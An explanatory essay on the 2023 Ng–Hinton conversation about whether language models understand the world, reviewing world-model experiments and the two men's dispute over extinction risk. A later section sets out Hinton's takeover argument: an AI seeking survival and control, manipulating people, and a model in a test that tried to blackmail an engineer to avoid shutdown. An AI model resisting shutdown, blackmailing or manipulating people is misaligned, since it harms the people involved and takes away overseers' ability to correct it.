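# Andrew Ng and Geoffrey Hinton on whether language models understand the world, and whether that question decides the dispute over AI risk

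## What did Ng and Hinton agree on in June 2023?

Andrew Ng and Geoffrey Hinton are computer scientists who did much to establish deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks behind today's AI. Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for that work, and later won a Nobel Prize. Ng once led the Google Brain research group, co-founded the online course company Coursera, and runs DeepLearning.AI, which teaches AI and publishes a newsletter called *The Batch*. They disagree about extinction risk, the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans, which Hinton takes very seriously and Ng doubts is large. In June 2023 they recorded a conversation about it and reported agreeing that AI scientists need a rough consensus on the risks, and that a shared view on technical questions, such as whether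 large language models understand the world, would help them reach one.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on LLMs, as are AI agents. Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text* illustrates the training with the sentence "Fuel costs an arm and a ___". The network gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap. The training algorithm then calculates the loss, which measures how far the prediction was from the real word, and adjusts the strengths of the network's connections to reduce the loss on this sentence slightly. It does the same for possibly billions of other sentences. To write a reply, the finished model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text, and repeats.

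Researchers disagree about whether that procedure produces any understanding, because it doesn't involve meaning explicitly. The sceptics' best-known phrase comes from a 2021 paper co-authored by the linguist Emily Bender, which describes an LLM as a "stochastic parrot", a system that recombines text it has seen "without any reference to meaning". The disagreement is partly about the word "understanding", which has several senses. It can mean having a world model, an internal representation of how things are that a system uses to make its predictions. It can also mean competent and consistent performance, or conscious comprehension of the kind a person has.

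A crux is a question on which two parties disagree, and on which agreement would bring their views on the main dispute closer. Suppose two engineers disagree about closing a bridge, and one thinks the main cable has corroded while the other thinks it is sound. The state of the cable is a crux, and an inspection could bring them together. But if both already believe the cable has corroded and still disagree about closing the bridge, an inspection that confirms the corrosion won't bring them closer. They must differ about something else, perhaps how much traffic the bridge carries.

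### From the Statement on AI Risk to the conversation

Ng had doubted the risk since at least 2015, when he likened worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #5*. Hinton's worry was more recent. He used to think that advanced AI was decades away, but by the spring of 2023 he expected AI smarter than a human in "5 to 20 years, but without much confidence", and in May he left Google to speak about the dangers.

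On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk. Its signatories say in a single sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named Hinton first and Bengio second. Goudarzi (2023), reporting the same day, counted more than 350 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

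The statement was deliberately short because David Krueger, the researcher who proposed the format, thought one sentence would draw wider agreement than a long letter. But it did not explain how extinction would come about, so a reader who did not already see the danger had no argument to examine.

Within days, Ng posted a video asking who could explain the extinction risk from AI to him. On 5 June, Lang (2023) passed the request on in *Andrew Ng wants to have a conversation about extinction risk from AI*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss such risks. Ng set out his position more fully in *Existential Risk?* (2023), a letter to readers of his newsletter. He wrote that he respected Hinton and Bengio but could not see how AI might pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction". The risks he did recognise were bias, inaccurate outputs, job losses and concentration of power.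 He also felt "an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind", and promised to talk to people who saw a danger and to report what he learned.

Ng talked to Hinton, among others, and posted their recorded conversation on Twitter (now X) on 11 June 2023, twelve days after the Statement came out. In October, he wrote in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* that he had sought out people who feared extinction and that he still thought it unlikely.

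### Why they wanted a consensus

The fullest written account of the conversation is Analytics India Magazine's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution*. By this account, Hinton wanted consensus because policymakers will go to researchers for technical opinions. If the researchers hold many different opinions, anyone with an agenda can "cherry-pick" the expert who suits it. Hinton saw a wide spread of views in the field, and even rival factions, and he wanted it to move past that stage. He thought it would be enough for researchers to agree on some of the major threats and on how urgent they are.

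Policymakers certainly had a range of views to choose from. Ng's letter that month relayed a remark by the Stanford computer scientist Chris Manning that AI has a "large, quiet majority" who build useful software and do not share the fears of the people who talk about existential risk. Ministers could cite the Statement if they wanted to act or Manning if they preferred to wait.

Ng and Hinton took climate science as their model. Climate scientists agree that the Earth has warmed substantially since the late nineteenth century and that human activity, mostly greenhouse gas emissions, is the main cause. A government can still choose to do little about the warming, but it can no longer easily find a group of experts who deny it.

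The comparison is weaker as an account of how AI scientists would reach such a consensus. Climate scientists agree about a recorded rise in temperature and its cause, whereas AI scientists would have to agree about the risk of an extinction that has not happened, caused by systems that nobody had built in June 2023. They would have to rely far more on argument and on extrapolation from present systems. Hinton had pointed to another difference a month earlier, in an interview carried by Insurance Journal (2023). He said that the remedy for climate change is easy to name, since people can stop burning carbon, but that with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do". So a consensus that the danger from AI is real would not produce a consensus on policy, though the climate consensus comes closer to doing so.

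Climate science also has the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses published research and reports to governments. AI had no such institution in 2023, and the gap has been only partly filled since. Bengio has led an international scientific report on AI, written by 96 experts and endorsed by 30 nations. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) calls the report the premier mechanism for gathering evidence for policy, but argues that there is still no real mechanism for turning such evidence into consensus. It proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, do this. The United Nations has also formed a scientific panel on AI, inspired by the climate panel. Most of the paper predates the UN panel, whose exact function it describes as still unclear.

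### Where understanding comes in

Ng and Hinton also reported agreeing that researchers could move closer on the risks by working out a common view on each of the underlying technical questions. Their example was whether LLMs understand the world, and Hinton put great weight on it. "So long as we have those differences" of opinion, he told Ng in a remark that Quanta Magazine quotes, "we are not going to be able to come to a consensus about dangers."

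His view is understandable, because someone who regards an LLM as a machine for recombining old text will probably find talk of it outwitting humanity absurd, while someone who thinks it grasps how the world works may not. Some people in the dispute fit this pattern. Bender, who helped coin "stochastic parrot", is one of the critics Ng cited in June as calling talk of AI doom a distraction from the technology's real harms.

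Ng and Hinton agreed that LLMs understand the world, so this question was not what divided them over extinction risk, which Ng doubted and Hinton feared. In *Does AI Understand the World?* (2023), a letter to his readers that August, Ng wrote that he and Hinton had discussed the idea and that it was "a point we both agreed on". Hinton's own words to Ng fit this. When he said that "some people" believe the models understand and "some people believe they are just stochastic parrots", he was describing a split among researchers, not between himself and Ng.

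Other sources support Ng's account of Hinton's view. Hinton later told Quanta Magazine that new theoretical work showed GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, to be "much more than a mere stochastic parrot". The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, who has argued with Hinton for years, wrote in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together* that Hinton thinks neural networks "understand" the world, while Marcus thinks they do not. He added that both of them were deeply worried about AI.

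Ng and Hinton may still have differed in how much understanding they saw. In August, Ng wrote cautiously that LLMs build complex enough models of the world that he felt comfortable saying they understand it "to some extent". He made no claim about consciousness. He also wrote that no widely accepted scientific test can separate real understanding from the appearance of it, so he considered the question one for philosophy. Analytics India Magazine's account includes a bolder claim, that the way LLMs predict words amounts to the kind of understanding our brains have. The speaker was probably Hinton, who has often compared LLMs to brains. If so, both men thought LLMs understand the world, but Hinton was more confident of it.

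Ng's caution is also a problem for the plan that he and Hinton had put forward two months earlier. They had offered understanding as an example of a technical question on which researchers could form a common view, but Ng was now calling it philosophical and saying that such debates "can rage on endlessly". The question is easier to investigate if it is narrowed to whether a network contains a world model, because researchers can look inside the network for one. Ng pointed to one such experiment, on a model trained on moves from the board game Othello.

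The word "probably" is needed above because the magazine's account does not clearly separate the two speakers. Whole paragraphs in the first person do not name the speaker, and phrases such as "he added" follow passages that could be from either man. In one passage, the speaker gives his personal view that LLMs seem to construct a world model, which suggests some level of understanding. This is close to what Ng wrote in August, but the surrounding paragraphs sound more like Hinton. The account is a fair guide to what they discussed, but it does not reliably show who said what.

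It is also factually misleading. According to the magazine, Hinton supported the people behind an open letter of March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Hinton did not sign that letter, though Bengio, Marcus and Elon Musk did. The magazine may have confused it with the Statement on AI Risk, which Hinton did sign and which does not mention a pause. Bengio signed both, as The Batch's *Bengio, Too, is Anxious About AI* noted at the time. The magazine is right that Ng opposed the pause, which he had discussed at length with LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, in a recording that survives as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*.

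### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Ng's letter indicates that he and Hinton agree on whether language models understand the world, at least if understanding means having a world model. That question therefore can't be the crux of their disagreement about extinction. People who cite the conversation can mean different things when they say that the dispute over AI risk depends on understanding, but if they mean that Ng and Hinton disagree about understanding in this sense, the letter contradicts them.

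They may instead mean that the field is divided over whether language models understand the world. That is true, and there are prominent people on both sides, with Bender and Marcus on one and Hinton and Ng on the other. But it doesn't show that this division has much to do with the one over extinction risk, because the two questions could divide the field into largely different groups.

Hinton told Ng that researchers cannot reach a consensus about AI's dangers while they still differ on whether language models understand the world. Together, the two men reported the weaker point that a shared view would help. Analytics India Magazine's account also ends with the weaker version, saying that a better grasp of what AI systems comprehend "will likely bring the research community closer" to similar conclusions. Nobody in the conversation seems to have said that agreement on understanding would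 be enough, and the two men are evidence that it is not, since they agree on understanding but still disagree about the dangers.

Testing the two versions requires different evidence. The claim that agreement about understanding is necessary is false if researchers can agree about the dangers without it. Hinton and Marcus seem to be an example, but two worried people are not a consensus across a field, and they may be worried about different things. The claim that agreement would help could be true despite many such examples, because it requires only that some researchers would revise their view of the danger if they changed their minds about understanding.

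## Do language models understand the world?

The answer depends on what "understanding" means. If it means having a world model, the clearest evidence comes from networks trained on board games and street directions. Researchers have found internal maps in these networks and shown that the networks use them. If it means competent and consistent performance, current AI can do work that few people can, but it still contradicts itself on simple tasks. If it means conscious comprehension, there is no agreed way to measure it.

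Both sides sometimes use evidence about one of these senses to support a claim about another. The experiments with Othello and the streets of Manhattan test for world models. The Skill-Mix test, the work on "potemkin understanding" and AI's recent mathematical proofs are about performance, while John Searle's Chinese Room is about conscious comprehension. Hinton's main argument is about how a network processes words, so it is closest to the world-model sense.

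Researchers were almost evenly split shortly before Ng and Hinton talked. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, cite a 2022 survey of people who work on language processing. Of the 480 who answered, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some nontrivial sense", and 49% disagreed. The question was about what is possible in principle, so those who agreed did not necessarily think that any model of the time understood anything.

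### Hinton's argument from features

In a keynote talk reported by Buntz (2024) in *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI's abilities*, Hinton began his argument with the objection that an LLM is just autocomplete. Old-fashioned autocomplete counts phrases, so it offers "chips" after "fish and" because "fish and chips" is common. Instead of using a table of phrases, an LLM converts each word into features, which are learned properties that the network represents as patterns of activity. "Lion" and "tiger" share many features because both animals are large, carnivorous and feline. The features of all the words in the passage then interact through the network's many layers to predict the features of the next word.

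The features start out random, and training adjusts them until they predict well. Hinton built a tiny network that learned this way in 1985, with about 1,000 connection strengths and 100 training examples, as a theory of how people learn what words mean. It combined two accounts of meaning that had seemed incompatible, one that a word's meaning is a set of features and the other that it is the word's relations to other words. In Hinton's network, the features are whatever allows words to predict one another, so both accounts are right. He concluded that turning words into features, letting the features interact and predicting the next word "is understanding", and that people understand language in much the same way.

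This describes LLMs accurately and rules out the idea that they look up stored phrases. Hinton's inference that people understand language the same way is weaker. He argues that the rival theory, in which people apply symbolic rules, never produced a working system. But LLMs could work without working the way people do, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. The argument also doesn't show how much a network understands. The 1985 network turned words into features too, and few people would say that it understood the world.

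Hinton makes a separate argument based on what language models can do. According to CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*, he was struck that Google chatbots could explain why a joke was funny, which had always been his criterion for real understanding.

Ng is more guarded. In *Does AI Understand the World?*, he said that LLMs understand "to some extent", relying mainly on the Othello experiment described below. He also pointed out that a model given extra training to follow instructions in English can follow them in other languages. This is hard to explain if the model has learned only which English words go together, and easier if it represents what an instruction means.

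### Stochastic parrots and the Chinese Room

People who call an LLM a "stochastic parrot" may mean several things. They may mean that it can only rearrange text it has seen, or that it learns surface statistics, such as which words tend to occur together, and has no model of what the text is about. Or they may mean that text alone can never supply meaning, because words get their meaning from things outside language.

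Surface statistics can look like understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer describe how BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance on a test of reasoning about arguments. Researchers found that words such as "not" in the answer options helped identify the correct one. When they removed these clues, BERT did little better than guessing. BERT is far behind today's models, but the example shows why sceptics don't accept a high test score as proof of understanding.

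The claim about meaning does not depend on scores. Mitchell and Krakauer illustrate it with the word "tickle". People know what a tickle is because they have bodies, whereas an LLM can only connect the word to other words. One reply is that much of a word's meaning lies in its connections to other concepts, and text is full of those. This reply, which is close to Hinton's view, works better for a word like "mortgage" than for "tickle".

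Searle published the Chinese Room argument in 1980. In Ng's retelling, an English speaker sits in a room with a rulebook for manipulating symbols. People slip Chinese text under the door, and the person translates it into English by following the rules, without understanding any Chinese. In Searle's original, the person writes replies in Chinese. Searle argued that a computer likewise appears to understand Chinese but does not.

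Ng gives the usual answer, the Systems Reply. The person may not understand Chinese, but the whole system of person, rulebook and paper does. Ng compares this to his own brain, in which no single neuron understands machine learning, though he hopes all of them together do. Searle responded that the person could memorise the rulebook, and so become the whole system, and still not understand a word of Chinese.

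Searle supposes that the room performs perfectly, so no test of performance can settle this dispute, however good LLMs become. The other two claims, about rearranged text and surface statistics, can be tested.

### A board inside the network

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small network of the same type as GPT on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The network was given only lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C4", with no description of the board or the rules. After it had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

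Memorisation couldn't explain this. The researchers trained another copy without any games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

The researchers tested whether the network kept track of the board by using probes, small models trained to read a given piece of information from a network's internal activity. For each square, a probe predicted whether the square was empty, black or white. The probes were wrong 1.7% of the time on the trained network and 26.2% on an untrained one.

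A probe might still pick up information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the internal board. They changed the network's activity until the probe's output showed, say, a black disc in place of a white one, then checked which moves the network predicted. If it was using the board, it should now predict the moves that would be legal in the altered position. It did so with an average of 0.12 errors per position over 1,000 test positions, against 2.68 if the edit had made no difference. The edit worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce, which could not have appeared in the network's training data.

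Kenneth Li explained the result with a parable in his article *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* in The Gradient. A crow outside a window hears two people calling out Othello moves and starts calling out legal moves itself. One of the players later finds birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like the board. When someone rearranges the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. Li concluded that the crow has a model of the game, but he declined to say whether it "understands" what it hears. Ng went further than Li and treated the experiment as evidence of understanding.

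Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the work with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. So a network can learn a world model, and not only surface statistics, just by predicting the next item in a sequence. But Othello is unusually easy to model. The board has 64 squares, and the list of moves determines exactly what is on each of them, whereas text about the real world is incomplete and often wrong.

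### The streets of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test using a street map of Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained three networks on directions for journeys, each giving a starting point, a destination and a list of moves such as "north" or "south-west". One network learned from shortest routes, another from slightly varied shortest routes, and a third from random routes.

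All three networks almost always proposed a legal turn. Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the networks had a coherent map. If they did, two routes to the same intersection, on the way to the same destination, should leave the same onward routes possible. The networks often failed this test. When the researchers reconstructed a map from the random-wanderings network's routes, it included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The shortest-routes network produced valid routes 99% of the time, but only 66% of the time when the researchers forced it off its chosen path at just 1% of turns.

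Vafa told the Harvard Gazette, in *Does AI understand?*, that the AI "didn't really have any kind of conception of Manhattan". That is too strong for the network trained on random wanderings. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside it and could read off the taxi's current intersection almost perfectly. When they changed the network's internal position to a different intersection near the destination, its move was right for the new position in 93% of 200 test cases, and in none of them without the edit.

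The network's errors came from tracking its position incorrectly. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, so a weak signal for one can activate another. On long journeys, it sometimes proposed a turn that was legal at that other intersection but not at its true position. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the true position, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

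The two networks trained on shortest routes had much poorer maps:

| Training routes | Score for treating routes to the same place alike (Vafa and colleagues; 1 is perfect) | Valid routes when half of all turns are forced detours (Vafa and colleagues) | Intersections that researchers could read reliably from inside the network (Beckmann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0% | 12.7% |
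| Varied shortest | 0.05 | 0% | 17.1% |
| Random wanderings | 0.50 | 93% | 99.6% |

The networks' behaviour was therefore misleading in both directions. The one trained on shortest routes made almost perfect turns with hardly any map, while the one trained on random wanderings had a good map but produced routes that suggested a bad one. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello, where the network trained on random games passed their tests and one trained on championship games failed them. Random games cover more of the board's possible positions, just as random wanderings cover more of the streets.

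Each of these networks learned one small world, but Vafa and colleagues also tested general LLMs, using puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a full set of clues. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were allowed, and scored 0.21 out of 1. GPT-4 is an old model, so its score is weak evidence about current ones. More recent work gives more support to the idea that LLMs have world models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, describes the evidence as "growing", and cites both the models' behaviour and the representations of space and time that researchers have decoded from inside the networks.

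### Can a parrot combine skills?

Hinton's conversation with Ng helped to inspire a test of whether LLMs only rearrange what they have seen. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) cites Hinton's remarks to Ng about the lack of agreement on whether LLMs are stochastic parrots, and one goal of its test is to reveal the kind of novelty he was asking about.

The test grew out of a theory that Arora and Goyal proposed in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023). They start from the idea that understanding a text takes several skills at once. To know who "they" refers to in "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," a reader needs to handle pronouns, understand what "because" implies and know something about councils and demonstrations. A model without these skills will predict the surrounding text less accurately.

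Arora and Goyal assume that each piece of text requires a few randomly selected skills, and that a model's prediction errors closely track its failures to understand. They also rely on scaling laws, the observed tendency of prediction error to fall as models and their training data grow. A tenfold increase in scale roughly halves the avoidable part of the error. When a model makes fewer errors, most skills and most combinations of skills must be involved in few of them. These assumptions imply that if a model is competent at single skills, a model ten times larger will be about as competent at pairs of skills, and one a hundred times larger at groups of four.

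The number of combinations soon becomes enormous. Quanta Magazine says that choosing four skills from 1,000 gives 1,000 to the fourth power, or a trillion, combinations. That figure counts the same four skills again each time they appear in a different order. There are 1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 ÷ 24, or about 41 billion, different sets of four skills, and about 8 trillion sets of five. The correction matters because Yu and colleagues estimate that a large training corpus has up to 50 billion sentences, so 41 billion combinations are not obviously too many for it to contain. The argument therefore requires combining more than four skills, or using rare ones.

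The actual test used 101 skills and 100 uncommon topics. In one example, GPT-4 had to write a few sentences about duelling that illustrated a metaphor, self-serving bias, a statistical syllogism and everyday physics. Its answer described a victory "as certain as an object's fall to the ground". GPT-4 earned full marks on 36% of five-skill combinations. When the researchers removed the most common skills and gave no credit for naming a skill outright, the figure was 12% for five skills and 8% for six.

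Even these low scores are evidence that GPT-4 produced combinations that were not in the corpus. On average, each remaining skill appeared in at most 1.44% of sentences and each topic in at most 0.22%. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of sentences in the corpus with a given topic and set of five skills is at most 0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50 billion, or about 0.07. So the corpus could contain at most about 7% of the combinations, while GPT-4 succeeded on 12%. Even if it had copied every available example, more than a third of its successes would have been new. With six skills, the corpus could contain only about 0.1% of the combinations, so nearly all of its successes would have been new.

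The calculation's weak point is its assumption that skills appear independently. Some skills probably appear together, and if so, the corpus contains more of the combinations than the calculation allows. Yu and colleagues checked the assumption only for pairs of skills. GPT-4 also graded its own work, with spot checks by the researchers, and each score counted the best of three attempts. The result was good evidence in 2023, though not proof, that the leading model could do more than rearrange its training text. Arora himself pointed out that the result doesn't show whether what the model writes is true.

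### Models that contradict themselves

A language model that can write something new may still use a concept inconsistently. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams work for people, despite covering only a tiny part of a subject, because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who wrongly thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake. If an LLM can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, it may pass the exam without understanding the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

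"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But after defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the time at producing an example and 40% of the time at editing one. They also misjudged whether something was an example about 27% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they did not.

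The rhyme is a convincing case, because a person who could give that explanation would hardly make that mistake. Other cases are less clear. One task was to spot psychological biases in Reddit posts, but many people can define the sunk cost fallacy without reliably noticing it in others. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, are also well out of date.

The problem persists. *PotARCin* (2026) tested five models on puzzles that require working out a rule from a few demonstrations. It counted only cases where a model had written the rule as a program that passed all the puzzle's examples. The models still often contradicted their own correct program when classifying examples or producing new ones. If understanding requires consistency, this counts against them, however well they perform elsewhere.

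### What the proofs of 2026 rule out

By late 2026, AI systems had proved results that mathematicians had sought for decades. A revised version of *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) cites a 2026 OpenAI paper, *Finite time blowup for Navier-Stokes*. The OpenAI paper's title refers to a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which is whether a smooth flow can break down after a finite time.

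These results are much stronger evidence against the parrot view than Skill-Mix was. Nobody needs to estimate whether the proof of an open problem was in the training data, because nobody had found one. The AI may have recombined known techniques, but human mathematicians do that too, so calling it a parrot for that reason would not distinguish LLMs from people. The proofs also make it very hard to maintain that the systems have only surface statistics, at least in mathematics, because a long proof fails if one step does not follow from the others, however much it sounds like a proof.

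The proofs are weaker evidence of consistency. A system can make many failed attempts before it finds a proof, and only the successful one needs to be right, so the proofs are compatible with the contradictions that *PotARCin* found. They are also weak evidence on whether words can get their meaning from text alone. Mathematical objects are defined by their relations to one another, so a lack of bodily experience should matter least in mathematics.

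The proofs also don't show whether models are conscious. Searle could accept every proof and still argue that a model, like his Chinese room, does mathematics without conscious understanding. *Agentic Large Language Models* finds little evidence of any kind about consciousness. Models sometimes describe themselves as conscious, but researchers generally consider such reports weak evidence, and there is no agreed measure to check them against.

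Hinton nevertheless thinks that AI is already conscious. In October 2023 he suggested only that chatbots might have subjective experience, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* (2023). He has since said in several interviews that advanced systems are conscious, CEOInterviews reports, though he seldom stresses it because it "puts people off from the other safety messages". He mainly argues that people are wrong about what consciousness is. In the abstract for his MIT talk *Living with Alien Beings*, he claims that most people have a "completely wrong theory" of subjective experience, even though they use the words successfully. If so, they may also be wrong about which things have it, but showing that LLMs do would take a further argument.

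Ng made no such claim in his letter, so the agreement between the two men covers world models but not consciousness.

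## Why do Ng and Hinton still disagree about the danger?

Hinton expects AI to become more intelligent than people and to seek control because that would help it achieve the goals people give it. He doubts that people could then stop it. Ng thinks an AI is very unlikely to turn against humanity. He also thinks it very unlikely that other systems would let it do so, or that it could kill everyone even if they did. Both men think LLMs understand the world to some extent, so they disagree mainly about what capable systems will do and how well safeguards will work.

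### Hinton's argument

Hinton has made broadly the same case since he left Google in May 2023. It runs in five steps:

1. Digital systems can share what they learn far faster than people can, so they will probably become more intelligent than people.
2. An AI agent with a goal will work out subgoals, and two of these help with almost any goal: staying in operation and gaining control.
3. Less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones, so people will struggle to keep control of such an agent.
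4. Keeping the agent away from weapons and machinery won't be enough, because a persuasive system can get people to act for it.
5. Once it has control, it may not need people, or may find them in the way.

The claim about sharing comes from how neural networks learn. A company can train many copies of one network on different data and average the changes to their connection strengths, so that every copy learns from what the others saw. In an interview transcribed in dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton compared this with speech. A sentence carries about 100 bits, whereas copies with a trillion connection strengths can exchange trillions of bits when they average. At one sentence every five seconds, a person would need about 1,600 years to pass on a trillion bits. The comparison overstates the difference in learning, because most of those bits are tiny numerical adjustments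 and one good sentence can teach a lot. But people can't average what they have learned in this way, because no two brains have the same wiring.

Hinton's example of a subgoal is getting to an airport when you want to travel from Switzerland to North America. Control is a more general subgoal because it makes most other things easier, and survival is another because a system that has been switched off can't achieve anything. So an AI would work out for itself that it had to survive, without anyone giving it a survival instinct. His evidence in 2025 was an LLM that tried to blackmail the engineer who was going to turn it off. He was probably referring to a test by Anthropic in which the engineer was fictional. If so, the case shows what a model may do in a situation designed to elicit such behavior, but not how often models do such things in ordinary use.

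Hinton bases his argument about control partly on a comparison with nature. In November 2026, he said that people supervising a much more intelligent AI would be like a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). The analogy is imperfect because people, unlike the child, build what they would supervise and choose how to train it. Hinton replies that nobody knows how to train AI systems reliably. The usual method rewards answers that people like, and a system can learn to produce those without having the goals its makers intended.

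Hinton has made the point about persuasion since 2023. In Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he says that AI could learn manipulation from novels and Machiavelli, and that systems that can't pull levers themselves "can certainly get us to pull levers".

These four steps lead to people losing control, but not necessarily to extinction. Hinton has suggested that AI might keep people around to run the power stations and then have no use for them. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that he also described a milder outcome in September 2026. In it, a "very benevolent" superintelligent AI would push people aside only when its task required it, though it would often take control to get things done. Whether a takeover kills everyone therefore depends on what the AI is trying to achieve and how much it cares about people.

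### Hinton's 20% estimate

Hinton puts the chance of AI killing everyone within 20 years at about 20%. When an interviewer suggested that figure in July 2025, he answered "More or less, yes", but he warned that such numbers are "all just gut feelings" and that there is no really good way to estimate them.

Hinton has been wrong about timing before. In 2016 he predicted that AI would be interpreting most medical images within about five years, with radiologists only checking its work. He now says he was off by about a factor of three. That is a reason to distrust his dates, but a dangerous system would still be dangerous if it took three times as long to arrive as he predicted.

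Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief, went further in September 2026 and said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. He called the extinction estimate, which Hinton has also given as 10% to 20%, "not grounded on science". Hinton answered that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said people would not board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing (Constantin, 2026, *'We're creating alien beings'*). The comparison explains why a 10% risk would be serious, but it isn't evidence that the risk is near 10%.

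Hinton's warnings became more urgent that autumn. After briefing senators on 16 September, he told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. In October he said that people were creating "alien beings" and had only a couple of years to adapt. He and Bengio joined hundreds of scientists in calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. In his November lecture he conceded that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed.

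### Ng's reasons for doubt

In 2023 Ng sought out people who were worried about AI, but they did not persuade him. Some worried that a bad actor would use AI to make a bioweapon. Others thought AI might wipe people out inadvertently, as people have done to other species. In October he wrote in The Batch that these arguments were "frustratingly vague" and came down to "it could happen". He added that he couldn't prove it wouldn't happen, any more than he could prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens here to wipe us out.

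The complaint is justified against the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, but less so against Hinton, who had already explained in public why an AI might seek control and how it might manipulate people. He had said much less, though, about how an AI in control would kill everyone.

Ng thinks the real risks lie in what people do with AI. In June 2023 he named bias, job losses and concentration of power. In December, in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he added unsafe medical devices and disinformation, and compared AI to an electric motor. A motor can power a blender or an armed drone, so governments regulate the drone and not the motor. He wanted them to treat AI the same way by regulating products, with stricter rules for those that reach more people. He called an AI system still being tested in a data centre "essentially a piece of math".

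He also thinks that extinction fears resemble earlier panics about technology. *Existential Risk?* mentions people who feared that lifts would cause brain fever and that recorded sound would harm babies. These examples are a good reason to ask for evidence, but they come from a website that collects fears that now look foolish, so they don't show how often warnings turn out to be right. Fears about AI also include the possibility that it will form its own plans, which no one feared of lifts. Ng himself noted another difference, that prominent scientists supported the fears of 2023.

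Ng and Hinton disagree about the risk of extinction by an AI acting on its own, but they are closer on deliberate misuse. In his 2023 letter *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*, Ng called misuse the main doomsday risk that deserved more study. He doubted that AI would make a bioweapon attack much easier, because an attack has many steps. If AI speeds up a step that takes 10% of the effort, at least 90% of the work remains. But he supported tighter safety and customer screening by companies that manufacture biological organisms. Hinton has proposed a similar check on companies that make chemicals from sequences that customers send them.

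### The exchange of October 2023

Ng argues that some companies benefit from fear of AI. At the end of October 2023 he told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" (AI that anyone may download and modify), "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He said that combining that fear with burdensome licensing had produced a "massively, colossally dumb idea". Business Insider quotes him calling the fear "a weapon for lobbyists".

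Hinton replied on X that Ng was claiming the extinction threat was "a big-tech conspiracy". He wrote that one fact did not fit this claim: "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat". SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) quotes both men.

A few days earlier, Ng had written that he didn't doubt that many of the people who feared extinction were sincere. Hinton's departure is good evidence of his own sincerity, but it doesn't show that no company profits from the fear. A company can also profit from a true warning, so arguing about motives can't settle how dangerous AI is.

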